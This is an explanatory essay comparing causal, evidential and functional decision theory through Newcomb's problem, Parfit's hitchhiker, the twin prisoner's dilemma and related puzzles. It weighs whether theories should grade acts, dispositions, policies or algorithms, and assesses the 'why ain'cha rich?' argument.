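# What makes one decision theory better than another

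## What do the rival decision theories say, and where do they disagree?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. A rational choice fits the agent's beliefs, which come in degrees, and its preferences, which numbers can represent. This yields a single answer for most everyday decisions, but not for a small family of problems that have divided the field since the 1970s. The rival theories are causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and, much more recently, functional decision theory (FDT).

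The best known of them is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) notes that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus. One reason may be that the parties disagree about both the problem and what a good decision theory would have to achieve. Resolving the second disagreement requires first knowing what each theory recommends.

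### Expected utility

Under all three theories, an agent should maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea with the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study.

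The reasoning fails because studying raises the chance of passing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for a similar case. If the student studies and has no fun, passing is worth 1 and failing is worth −8. If the student has fun instead, passing is worth 5 and failing is worth −2. The chance of passing is 90% with study and 20% without. Studying then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

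In general form:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ if A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

Here A is an act, and S₁, S₂ and so on are possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains. P(Sᵢ if A) is the probability of state Sᵢ if the agent performs A. U(A & Sᵢ) is the utility of the outcome, a number for how much the agent values doing A in that state, and Σᵢ is the sum over all the states. Everyone in this dispute accepts the formula, but they disagree about what "if" means in it.

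### Three readings of "if"

Evidential decision theorists read it as ordinary conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of Sᵢ given A, defined as P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero. According to EDT, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. In effect, the agent asks which act would be the best news. The sum includes any correlation between act and state, whatever produced it. The theory therefore needs no concept of causation, which its defenders count in its favour because causation is notoriously hard to define.

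Causal decision theorists think that it counts too much. Suppose that someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will come up heads as well, but it does nothing to bring that about. Deliberation, on the causal view, should attend to what an act would bring about and disregard what it merely indicates. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, therefore start from propositions of the form "if I were to do A, then S would happen":

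EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ) · U(A & Sᵢ)

The box-arrow stands for "if the agent were to do A, Sᵢ would obtain", and P(A □→ Sᵢ) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in that conditional. When she supposes that she acts differently, she holds the past fixed and does not "backtrack", that is, infer that something earlier must have been different too. According to CDT, the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. If the states lie wholly outside her influence, P(A □→ Sᵢ) equals P(Sᵢ), and the same weights apply to every act. David Lewis's 1981 version reaches this simpler form by including the causal facts in the states, so that each state specifies how everything the agent cares about depends on what she does. The variants of CDT agree on the standard cases.

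Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) introduced FDT in *Functional Decision Theory*. They agree with causal theorists that agents shouldn't evaluate choices by conditional probability, but disagree about what the agent should imagine changing. An agent's choice is the output of a decision algorithm, and the same algorithm may be running elsewhere, in the head of a twin or inside a predictor's model of the agent. Under FDT, the agent should choose as if fixing the algorithm's output wherever someone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but it would be odd to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other stayed the same.

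They write the three theories in one notation, borrowing the "do" operator from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. The agent picks the act *a* that maximises

- for EDT: E(V | Act = *a*, Obs = *x*)
- for CDT: E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
- for FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value under P, the agent's probability distribution. Act is the variable for what the agent physically does, and Obs = *x* records what she has observed. G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The operation do(…) sets a variable to a value, updates everything downstream of it in G and leaves the rest unchanged. In CDT the arrows are causal, and do(…) sets the physical act. In FDT the graph also includes logical and mathematical dependence, and do(…) sets FDT(P, G, *x*), the output of the decision algorithm when its inputs are P, G and *x*.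 An EDT or CDT agent updates her beliefs on *x* before comparing acts, while an FDT agent uses *x* only to pick out which output she is setting. Two of the cases below depend on this difference.

The FDT formula has a weaker foundation than the others. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Worse, if an algorithm returns "take one box" on a given input, it does so of mathematical necessity, so an agent who imagines a different output is imagining something impossible. This causes little trouble in the standard problems, because their descriptions stipulate that the predictor tracks the agent's reasoning, and we can add the relevant arrow by hand. In a less clearly specified case, the theory's recommendation would depend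 on a graph that no one yet knows how to construct.

All three formulas give the same number when an act correlates only with things it causes, as in the example of the student and the exam. They give different numbers in Newcomb-like problems, where an act is evidence about a state that affects the payoff but that the act does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands before two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on a forecast that a predictor has already made. If she forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box ("one-boxing"), she put the million in it. If she forecast that the agent would take both ("two-boxing"), she left it empty. Her forecasts are right for 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. She has now left, and the agent knows all of this. Each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

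| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT weights each payoff by its probability given the agent's choice. The million is there with probability 0.99 given that she one-boxes, and with probability 0.01 given that she two-boxes. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favours one-boxing.

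The predictor does not need to be anywhere near that good. Write R for her accuracy. One-boxing is then worth R × 1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000, which simplifies to 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. One-boxing comes out ahead when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

that is, when 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor who beats a coin toss by more than a twentieth of a percentage point is enough. Nozick himself supposed that everybody would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60%; at that figure EDT already sets $600,000 against $401,000. Neal thinks that Nozick misjudged people here, and that many would take the single box.

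An EDT agent must apply R to herself, which she may do only if nothing else she knows bears on the forecast. Neal criticizes a published story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. A contestant who is one, and who knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty. She learns nothing further from the predictor's 99% record across all contestants, and the case is no longer Newcomb's problem.

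Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant because the forecast is in the past and the agent's choice cannot affect it. Let *p* be her credence that the million is there. One-boxing is worth *p* × 1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000, which equals *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

Many two-boxers prefer to argue without expected values. Whether or not the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. This argument from dominance needs care, because the student who talked himself out of studying also argued from dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give another example where such an argument fails. An extortionist in a car park will smash a driver's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, she is $10 better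 off if she has not paid. But she should pay, since a new windshield costs $1,000 and her payment determines whether she will need one. The principle that looks sound is causal dominance. One act causally dominates another when it is better in every state that the acts do not causally affect. The driver affects the state of her windshield and the student affects whether he passes, so the principle does not apply to either of them. The agent in Newcomb's problem does not affect the contents of the box, so two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing.

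Any act that causally dominates another also has a higher causal expected utility, so CDT never permits choosing the dominated act. Spencer and Wells, though two-boxers, deny that choosing it is always irrational. They first present a counterexample to CDT, then use it to argue against causal dominance. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater divides $100 between boxes A and B, and the agent may take A, B or an envelope containing $40. If he predicted that she would take A, he put all the money in B. If he predicted B, he put it all in A, and if he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Since the boxes always hold $100 between them, at least one has a causal expected value of $50 or more, and CDT rules out the envelope. But an agent who takes a box will probably find it empty, so Spencer and Wells say that she should take the envelope.

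An FDT agent facing the original two boxes calculates the same expected payoffs as an EDT agent, but by different reasoning. When she imagines her algorithm returning "one box", the predictor's model of that algorithm returns "one box" too, and the million is there with probability 0.99. When she imagines it returning "both", the probability is 0.01. She compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. She thinks it is a mistake to vary her own output while holding fixed a competent forecast of it, though she does not believe that her choice changes the past.

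A few philosophers dispute even these standard verdicts. Ellery Eells argued that EDT, properly applied, recommends two-boxing, and Wolfgang Spohn argued that CDT recommends one-boxing. Neal defends CDT and two-boxing for any predictor anyone could build today. He makes an exception for a near-perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation, so her choice might well cause the million to be in the box.

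### Four more cases

The **transparent Newcomb problem** differs from the original only in that the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put in the million only if she forecast that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Faced with two full boxes, CDT and EDT agents take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and they already know what the boxes contain. An FDT agent takes only the million, because she compares what would follow from each output of her algorithm, including whether she would see a full box at all. By that comparison, one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000.

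In the **smoking lesion** problem, smoking and a fatal cancer are correlated only because a hidden lesion tends to cause both. The agent values the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, since neither the act nor the algorithm's output affects whether she gets cancer. EDT, on the usual reading, recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion and so will get cancer. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". They argue that the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, and that once the agent notices this desire, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking too. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who use the problem against EDT, call the problem badly confused and advise philosophers to stop using it.

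The **twin prisoner's dilemma** sets the agent against a psychological duplicate in another room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. A CDT agent defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An EDT agent cooperates because cooperating is excellent evidence that the twin cooperates, and an FDT agent cooperates because one algorithm determines both choices. David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem share a structure. He reasoned that the best way to predict someone's choice is to watch a replica of him in a replica of his predicament, and that the other prisoner is such a replica.

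**Parfit's hitchhiker** is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival, but she cannot enforce the debt. Being left behind would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent would refuse to pay because he sees nothing to gain by it, and an EDT agent would refuse because he already knows he is safe. Neither can sincerely promise to pay, so the driver will most likely leave both in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so he probably gets the ride. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the transparent Newcomb problem with the city in place of the full box.

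| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain (smoke, on the tickle defence) | smoke |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | do not pay | do not pay | pay |

On the standard readings, any two of the theories disagree in at least one case in the table. FDT disagrees with both of the older theories in the transparent problem and in the city, so it is not a compromise between them.

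### Choosing, and judging a theory

One dispute is about what to do, namely whether to leave the $1,000 in its box and whether to pay the driver. The other is about what would show that a theory gives good advice. People can agree on the choice and still disagree about the standard. Spencer and Wells, for example, favor taking both boxes but reject the principle most two-boxers have used to defend that choice.

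More arithmetic will not settle the dispute, because a two-boxer can accept that the conditional expectations are $990,000 and $11,000, and a one-boxer can accept that both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. As Spencer and Wells observe, neither side can win by citing its own formula, since the other side typically rejects it. Causal dominance was supposed to give two-boxers an independent argument, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so two-boxing dominates if one holds fixed whatever the act does not cause but loses if one holds fixed the match between the algorithm and the forecast.

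They would rather compare how much utility the followers of each theory obtain. This is the basis of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, which holds that a theory is mistaken if those who follow it foreseeably end up poorer. Causal decision theorists usually reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Some also grant that an agent who expects to meet the predictor would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box. They still insist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that one-boxing itself is irrational, even for an agent who was rational to cultivate that disposition.

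## Should we grade acts, dispositions, policies or algorithms?

Some causal decision theorists say it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, yet irrational to one-box. They grade the choice separately from the disposition, which is a standing tendency to choose a certain way in a certain situation. Many of their critics think the two grades have to match. It matters which one we grade, because a theory that looks best when we grade single choices can look poor when we grade the people who make them.

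### The candidates

CDT and EDT both grade acts. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, calls their shared approach "straightforward maximisation", which means choosing whatever has the greatest expected utility at the time of decision. The two theories calculate expected utility differently, but both assign it to acts at the moment of choice. James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, retells Newcomb's problem in a way that makes grading the act look sensible. A rich psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. He tells her that on Friday he paid a million into her account if he expected her to refuse the bill, and nothing otherwise. Refusing the bill now adds nothing to the account. David Lewis defended two-boxers similarly, writing that when they chose "there were no millions to be had". On this view, a two-boxer who goes home with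 $1,000 took the better of the options she had.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier moved the test of rationality from acts to dispositions. His criterion, as quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), is that a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect his choices to yield at least as much utility as the choices he would make with any other disposition. Under this view, which Gauthier called constrained maximisation, an agent still maximises utility, but over dispositions rather than acts, and the best disposition may require her to pass up a gain when the time comes.

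Edward McClennen evaluated plans instead. His "resolute chooser" works out which plan is best, resolves to follow it, and later does so even if another act has come to look more attractive. But the agent needs a chance to resolve in advance. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem she has none, because she first hears of the prediction when the boxes are already in front of her. As Greene points out, under resolute choice she should therefore take both boxes.

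A theory can avoid this if its verdicts depend on what the agent would have committed herself to, whether or not she ever thought about it. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory, which has causal and evidential versions, works this way. It grew out of an argument about self-binding. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had defended standard decision theory by arguing that a rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves in advance. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) argues against this defence. Greene makes a similar complaint with an analogy. A hitchhiker with enough charm could talk the driver into a free ride, but nobody would conclude that the driver punishes other hitchhikers for lacking charm.

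Algorithms entered the debate last, with Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the forerunner of FDT. It represented the decision-maker as a computational process whose result may be correlated with the results of other processes. FDT keeps this representation and grades the computation's output. An FDT agent does not compare algorithms, though Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant that runs through a list of decision functions and copies whichever would do best. They find that the agent would still have to imagine the function she really uses behaving differently from how it does, because that is the function the predictor forecasts.

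Their preferred version of FDT compares policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation the agent might make, though they say this matters only in certain problems with several agents. But when they argue that FDT is the better theory, they compare whole theories by how well their followers fare.

### The hitchhiker, graded four times

We can measure these differences in dollars using Parfit's hitchhiker. We keep the $1,000 fare and the $1,000,000 loss from before, and assume the driver's 99% accuracy applies to both payers and refusers.

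In town, he can pay and lose $1,000 or keep the money and lose nothing. Keeping it is the better act by $1,000, however skilled the driver is, because she has already brought him there.

In the desert, one can ask what sort of person it would be best for him to be. Someone who would pay gets the ride with probability 0.99, and can expect

0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.

Someone who would keep the money gets the ride only when the driver misjudges him:

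0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

The payer's expected outcome is $979,010 better than the refuser's. The payer would still do better if the driver's predictions were only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability *q*, the payer can expect −1,000*q* − 1,000,000(1 − *q*) and the refuser −1,000,000*q*, so the payer does better whenever *q* exceeds about 0.5003.

The policy "pay if you reach town" earns the same −$10,990, and so does an algorithm whose output in town is "pay". But those figures are calculated from a time before the driver decides. If we evaluate the same policies once the hitchhiker has arrived, keeping the money wins by $1,000, just as the act did. Greene raises this objection to Gauthier's general proposal, which was that an agent should later carry out a plan if following it maximises expected utility at some time. Gauthier didn't specify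 the time, and if it is after the driver's decision, the proposal gives the same advice as straightforward maximisation. So evaluating policies instead of acts helps only if we evaluate them from an early enough time. Greene's own theory evaluates plans from "the beginning".

It also matters what the driver detects. Parfit imagined a man whose beliefs show on his face, and Gauthier imagined people whose dispositions are open to view. John Broome told a similar story about a shepherd whose intentions a wolf can read. The wolf will let the flock pass in return for the juiciest lamb, which the shepherd is to hand over once the flock is safe. Greene argues that all three chose the wrong thing to detect. A driver who learns that the hitchhiker sincerely believes he will pay, but who expects him to change his mind on the way, has no reason to stop. She cares about his state of mind only as a guide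 to what he will do in town. If Greene is right, a disposition to pay earns the ride only if it will last until the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine.

### Does a good disposition justify the act?

The dispute about acts and dispositions turns on a principle that would carry the good grade across from one to the other:

If a disposition is rational to have, then acting on it is rational.

We can call this the transfer principle. If you accept it and agree that the hitchhiker does well to be a payer, you must also say that he is right to pay. Someone who rejects the principle can admire the disposition and still think the payment is a waste of $1,000.

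Gauthier's case for the principle starts from an example he took from Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each would do better with the other's help. But once the first farmer has his harvest in, helping his neighbour is work that gains him nothing. If he is a straightforward maximiser, he will not do it, and a neighbour who can see this will leave him to harvest alone. A farmer disposed to return the favour gets the help, so his disposition is the rational one by the standard of how well his choices serve him. Anyone who calls him irrational for returning the favour is treating as rational a way of choosing that would have lost him his neighbour's help. Gauthier would rather judge dispositions by their utility, and choices by the dispositions they express.

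Yudkowsky and Soares have a shorter argument to the same end. CDT and EDT agents with advance notice of the transparent Newcomb problem would precommit to leaving the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. This will not persuade someone who thinks we should grade acts, because precommitting is itself an act that causes the predictor to fill the box, while leaving the $1,000 behind once the box is full has no such effect. Inferring that leaving the money is rational because precommitting to leave it is rational assumes the transfer principle. The argument therefore shows what follows from that principle but gives no reason to accept it.

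Parfit thought the principle false. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* restates the case against it, beginning with a demon who scans people's brains and tortures everyone who reasons better than some low baseline. It would be wise to take a pill that dulls one's reason, but the muddled choices one makes afterwards aren't necessarily wise. Readers replied that the demon punishes people for how they think, whereas the driver and the predictor respond only to what people would do. A defender of transfer can restrict it to cases where the rewards depend only on that.

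That restriction doesn't help with Chappell's other example, which he adapted from Parfit. Tom has a transparent disposition to carry out his threats at any cost to himself. He straps on a bomb and tells his neighbour Joe to shine his shoes, and Joe sensibly gets to work. Later Joe takes a pill that makes him, just as transparently, someone who ignores threats whatever the cost. Tom sees this and leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe anyway. Joe ignores the threat, and both die.

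Suppose a lifetime of shoe-shining would cost Joe the equivalent of $100,000 and death would cost him $10,000,000. Taking the pill is a good bet as long as the chance that Tom slips is below 1%. But if Tom does slip, following the disposition costs Joe $10,000,000 and saves him at most $100,000. Tom, unlike the demon, was also responding to what Joe would do.

Gauthier's side could accept that Joe made a good bet, lost it, and was right to the end, but few people will find that easy to believe. Adjusting the disposition so that Joe ignores threats except when Tom really makes one would not help, because that is a disposition to give in, and Tom would see it and start making threats again.

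A more promising move is to weaken the principle so that an act inherits the disposition's good grade only if the agent, in performing it, still does better than he would have done without the disposition. The hitchhiker passes, because he pays $1,000 in a town he would very probably never have reached had he been a refuser. Joe fails, because without the pill he would be alive and shining shoes. This sorts the two cases as most people would. But if Joe follows the weakened principle, he will give in once threatened, and if Tom can see that, he has no reason not to threaten him. The weakened principle therefore supports keeping promises but doesn't help with deterrence, where the disposition is useful only because the agent would act on it even when doing so was ruinous.

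Chappell also answers Yudkowsky's slogan that a rational agent should never envy someone else's "mere choices". In Yudkowsky's illustration, Rachel takes both boxes and envies Irene, who took one. Chappell replies that Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice. She wishes that she had had Irene's disposition while the predictor was watching and had then surprised everyone by taking both boxes. That would be the best outcome, if an agent could arrange it.

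### Having the disposition without the act

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if at midnight tonight she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She doesn't have to drink it to be paid. If she has the intention at midnight, the money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink, and she is free to change her mind.

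Earning the million is harder than it sounds, because she has to form the intention to drink. She knows that by tomorrow afternoon the payment will already be settled, and that drinking will then only make her sick for a day. If she grades acts, she expects that she won't drink. It is hard to see how she can intend to drink while fully expecting to decide against it for good reasons, however much she wants to have the intention.

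Someone who accepts the transfer principle can form the intention at midnight more easily. Having the intention is rational, because it earns her $1,000,000 in exchange for a day's illness. By the principle, it is then rational to drink the toxin, so she can expect to drink it and sincerely intend to. The awkward consequence is that she drinks it in the afternoon, when the money is already in the bank. Drinking is also rational under the weakened principle, because even with the illness she is better off than she would have been without the intention.

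Greene thinks the puzzle is no threat to straightforward maximisers. Under their theory, they should acquire the intention before midnight if they can, and drop it after midnight. He thinks both recommendations are correct and says that maximisers are as likely as anyone to get the money. He sees a problem only if the billionaire pays according to a reliable forecast of whether the person will drink. Maximisers then lose the million because they would choose not to drink. The two versions also differ in whether binding oneself to drink secures the money. Kavka supposed that it would in his puzzle, but McClennen noticed that it guarantees only the drinking, since one can be bound to do something without intending to do it. If payment depends on the forecast, binding does secure the money.

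Greene is surely right that rewarding a forecast is different from rewarding an intention. His claim that maximisers do as well as anyone in the original puzzle is less secure. It holds if a drug or a hypnotist can install the intention. But if the agent has to form it through deliberation, knowing that she will be advised to drop it is an obstacle that a person who accepts the transfer principle doesn't face.

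The hitchhiker can rarely get what Rachel wishes for. A competent driver looks for a disposition to pay that will last through the journey, and a man with that disposition pays. He can get the ride and keep his money only in the rare case where the driver misjudges him. This doesn't prove the transfer principle, because two things can be inseparable in practice and still deserve different grades, just as a medicine can be worth taking even though it tastes foul.

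### Grading everything separately

Moral philosophers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Act consequentialists judge acts by their results. Rule consequentialists judge sets of rules by their results and judge an act by whether it conforms to the best rules, so for them the right act need not have the best consequences. Shelly Kagan calls whatever a theory evaluates an "evaluative focal point". Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defended a global consequentialism that makes everything a focal point. In *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, Ord explains that this view assesses acts, rules, motives and everything else by the relevant consequences, and he considers it simpler and more expressive than the version that covers only acts. Global consequentialists have no use for the transfer principle, because they grade each thing separately and no grade passes from one thing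 to another.

William MacAskill applies this framework to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He says he cannot tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares mean to assess acts, agents, characters, decision procedures or the outputs of decision procedures. He finds that they most often ask which theory would bring an agent the most utility over her life if she ran it. In that case, FDT assesses acts as rule consequentialism does, by whether they conform to something else that has good results, while CDT and EDT assess acts directly. He concludes that it is odd to treat the three as rivals.

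MacAskill's alternative is a global version of expected utility theory. For any *x* one can evaluate, the right *x* is the one that maximises expected utility. If one reads expected utility causally, the result is global CDT. Under global CDT, defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Some philosophers call such a person's cooperation "rational irrationality". MacAskill thinks this is a poor description because no single thing is both rational and irrational, since the act is irrational but the disposition that produces it is rational to have.

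This explains the hitchhiker case well, but MacAskill claims more for it when he says that global CDT can get everything one might want from FDT. He says it is good to be a cooperator if one will face such dilemmas repeatedly, if one's past conduct affects who will deal with one later, or if other people can tell what one is like. None of these conditions holds in a twin prisoner's dilemma played once between duplicates in separate rooms who cannot inspect each other. If the agent had been a cooperator instead, that would not have affected her twin. Global CDT therefore rates defecting as the better act and being a defector as the better disposition. FDT recommends cooperating, because one algorithm determines both choices. So FDT and CDT disagree about more than whether to grade people or their acts.

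In a reply to MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski answers the charge of vagueness with updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that he prefers. It grades policies by their expected utility under the agent's prior, meaning her probabilities before she observes anything. MacAskill objects that this leads to silly choices. Suppose a man at first expected that he would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility under his prior, but he should obviously eat the hummus.

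Demski's answer to MacAskill's counterexample illustrates how to grade a policy. Suppose the prior gives avocado a 60% chance of being the man's favourite sandwich and hummus 40%, and that eating his favourite is worth 1 and eating the other is worth 0. By that prior, "always eat avocado" has an expected value of 0.6, "always eat hummus" 0.4, and "taste both and eat whichever I like" 1. Under the last policy, which is the best, a man who prefers hummus eats hummus, so the counterexample fails. Grading policies by the prior does lead to different recommendations from grading acts by present beliefs in some other cases, such as the transparent Newcomb problem, where what the agent would do on seeing a full box affects whether she sees one.

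*The Ambitions of Consequentialism* argues that consequentialism is most plausible as a theory only of how to act, and that other evaluative questions have other kinds of answer. A causal theorist could likewise limit CDT to acts, and would lose less than it seems. Whenever an agent can change her dispositions, for instance by taking Joe's pill, doing so is an act, and CDT already tells her whether to do it. A separate grade for dispositions adds something only when she has no choice about them, in which case it can't serve as advice to her.

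### Where in the chain to intervene

The candidates are easier to compare if we draw each problem as a causal chain and ask where in the chain we imagine a change under each theory. In Newcomb's problem, as it is usually told, the agent's disposition causes both the forecast and her act. Changing only her act leaves the forecast as it was, while changing her disposition early enough changes the forecast too. Under FDT, we imagine a change even further back, in the output of an algorithm that other people may also be running.

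| What one imagines changing | Newcomb's problem | Hitchhiker, in town | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act alone | both boxes | keep the money | defect | smoke |
| The agent's disposition, before any forecast | one box | pay | defect | smoke |
| The algorithm's output, wherever it is run | one box | pay | cooperate | smoke |

The verdict in the lesion column is the same in every row because the lesion is causally prior to anything the agent might change, so neither a new habit nor a new conclusion would remove it. In the twin case, the disposition belongs to one prisoner but both share the algorithm, so the verdicts in the two lower rows differ. A pluralist can accept every row as a true account of one kind of rationality and accept that these kinds conflict.

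The table holds only for the causal stories usually told about these problems. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and who has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, and the forecasts may still be better than chance. But changing the agent's act, her disposition or the output of her algorithm would not change the forecast, because it depends on her nationality. The answer in all three rows is then to take both boxes. If she knows her own nationality, EDT also recommends taking both, for the same reason as when a contestant knows she is the kind of philosophy student the predictor is asking about.

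## Do richer agents choose better?

Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up far richer on average, because it follows from the predictor's stated accuracy. Since the 1970s they have argued that the poorer group still made the better choice.

### The argument and the slogan

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price set out the "why ain'cha rich?" argument premise by premise in 2012. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes their version, which in slightly different words runs:

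1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So anyone who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem takes an option that is foreseeably worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is rational because, in their view, it is rational to follow a strategy that everyone knows will do better on average, even if it is irrational by the standard of causal decision theory. The advantage must be foreseeable, which rules out luck. A lottery winner ends up richer than people who didn't buy a ticket, but nobody could have told him so in advance, whereas a two-boxer can work out before choosing that he will probably leave with $1,000.

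Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, warns against an argument for one-boxing that assumes EDT. Its premises are that one-boxing has the highest expected return, and that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. One-boxing has the highest expected return in the sense EDT uses, so the second premise just states EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average, and supposedly the best explanation is that EDT gives them rational advice.

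Yudkowsky put the thought more bluntly in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Read the Sequences, January 2008): "Rational agents should WIN." Winning means getting whatever one values, which may include other people's happiness. He criticizes people who predictably lose and call the losing choice reasonable. He would rather find out which agents leave with the most money and work out from them what is reasonable. He also imagines a higher-stakes case in which a parent has a daughter with a disease that is 90% fatal. One box contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the other may contain a serum with a 95% chance. Yudkowsky expects the parent to want very badly for one-boxing to be the reasonable choice. That may be so, but a two-boxer can feel the higher stakes too, since he thinks leaving a serum behind lowers the daughter's chances.

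### What each group had in front of it

Gibbard and Harper gave the standard causal reply, which Lewis and Joyce later endorsed. A one-boxer who got the million would have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who got $1,000 would have had nothing by taking only the opaque box. When Rachel, a two-boxer, envies Irene, a one-boxer, she is, in Joyce's words, "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

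Wells illustrates the reply with a game he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at each player's eyes and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges them blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes only that box, while Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Each month Blue collects $1,000,000 and Green $1,000, yet Blue wastes $1,000 by leaving the other box behind. If Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, Wells thinks this property plays the same part as blue eyes, because it explains why one-boxers are rich without implying that they chose well.

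Bluecomb shows that the richer group can be the more foolish one, but not that this happens in Newcomb's problem, because evidential theorists can distinguish the two cases. Blue knows the colour of her eyes, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as it did for the Scottish and English players who knew their own nationality. Yudkowsky makes a different distinction. He grants that a being who rewarded people for having a gene would prove nothing about rationality, but says that Newcomb's problem is a fair contest because the predictor rewards a choice, however the agent arrives at it.

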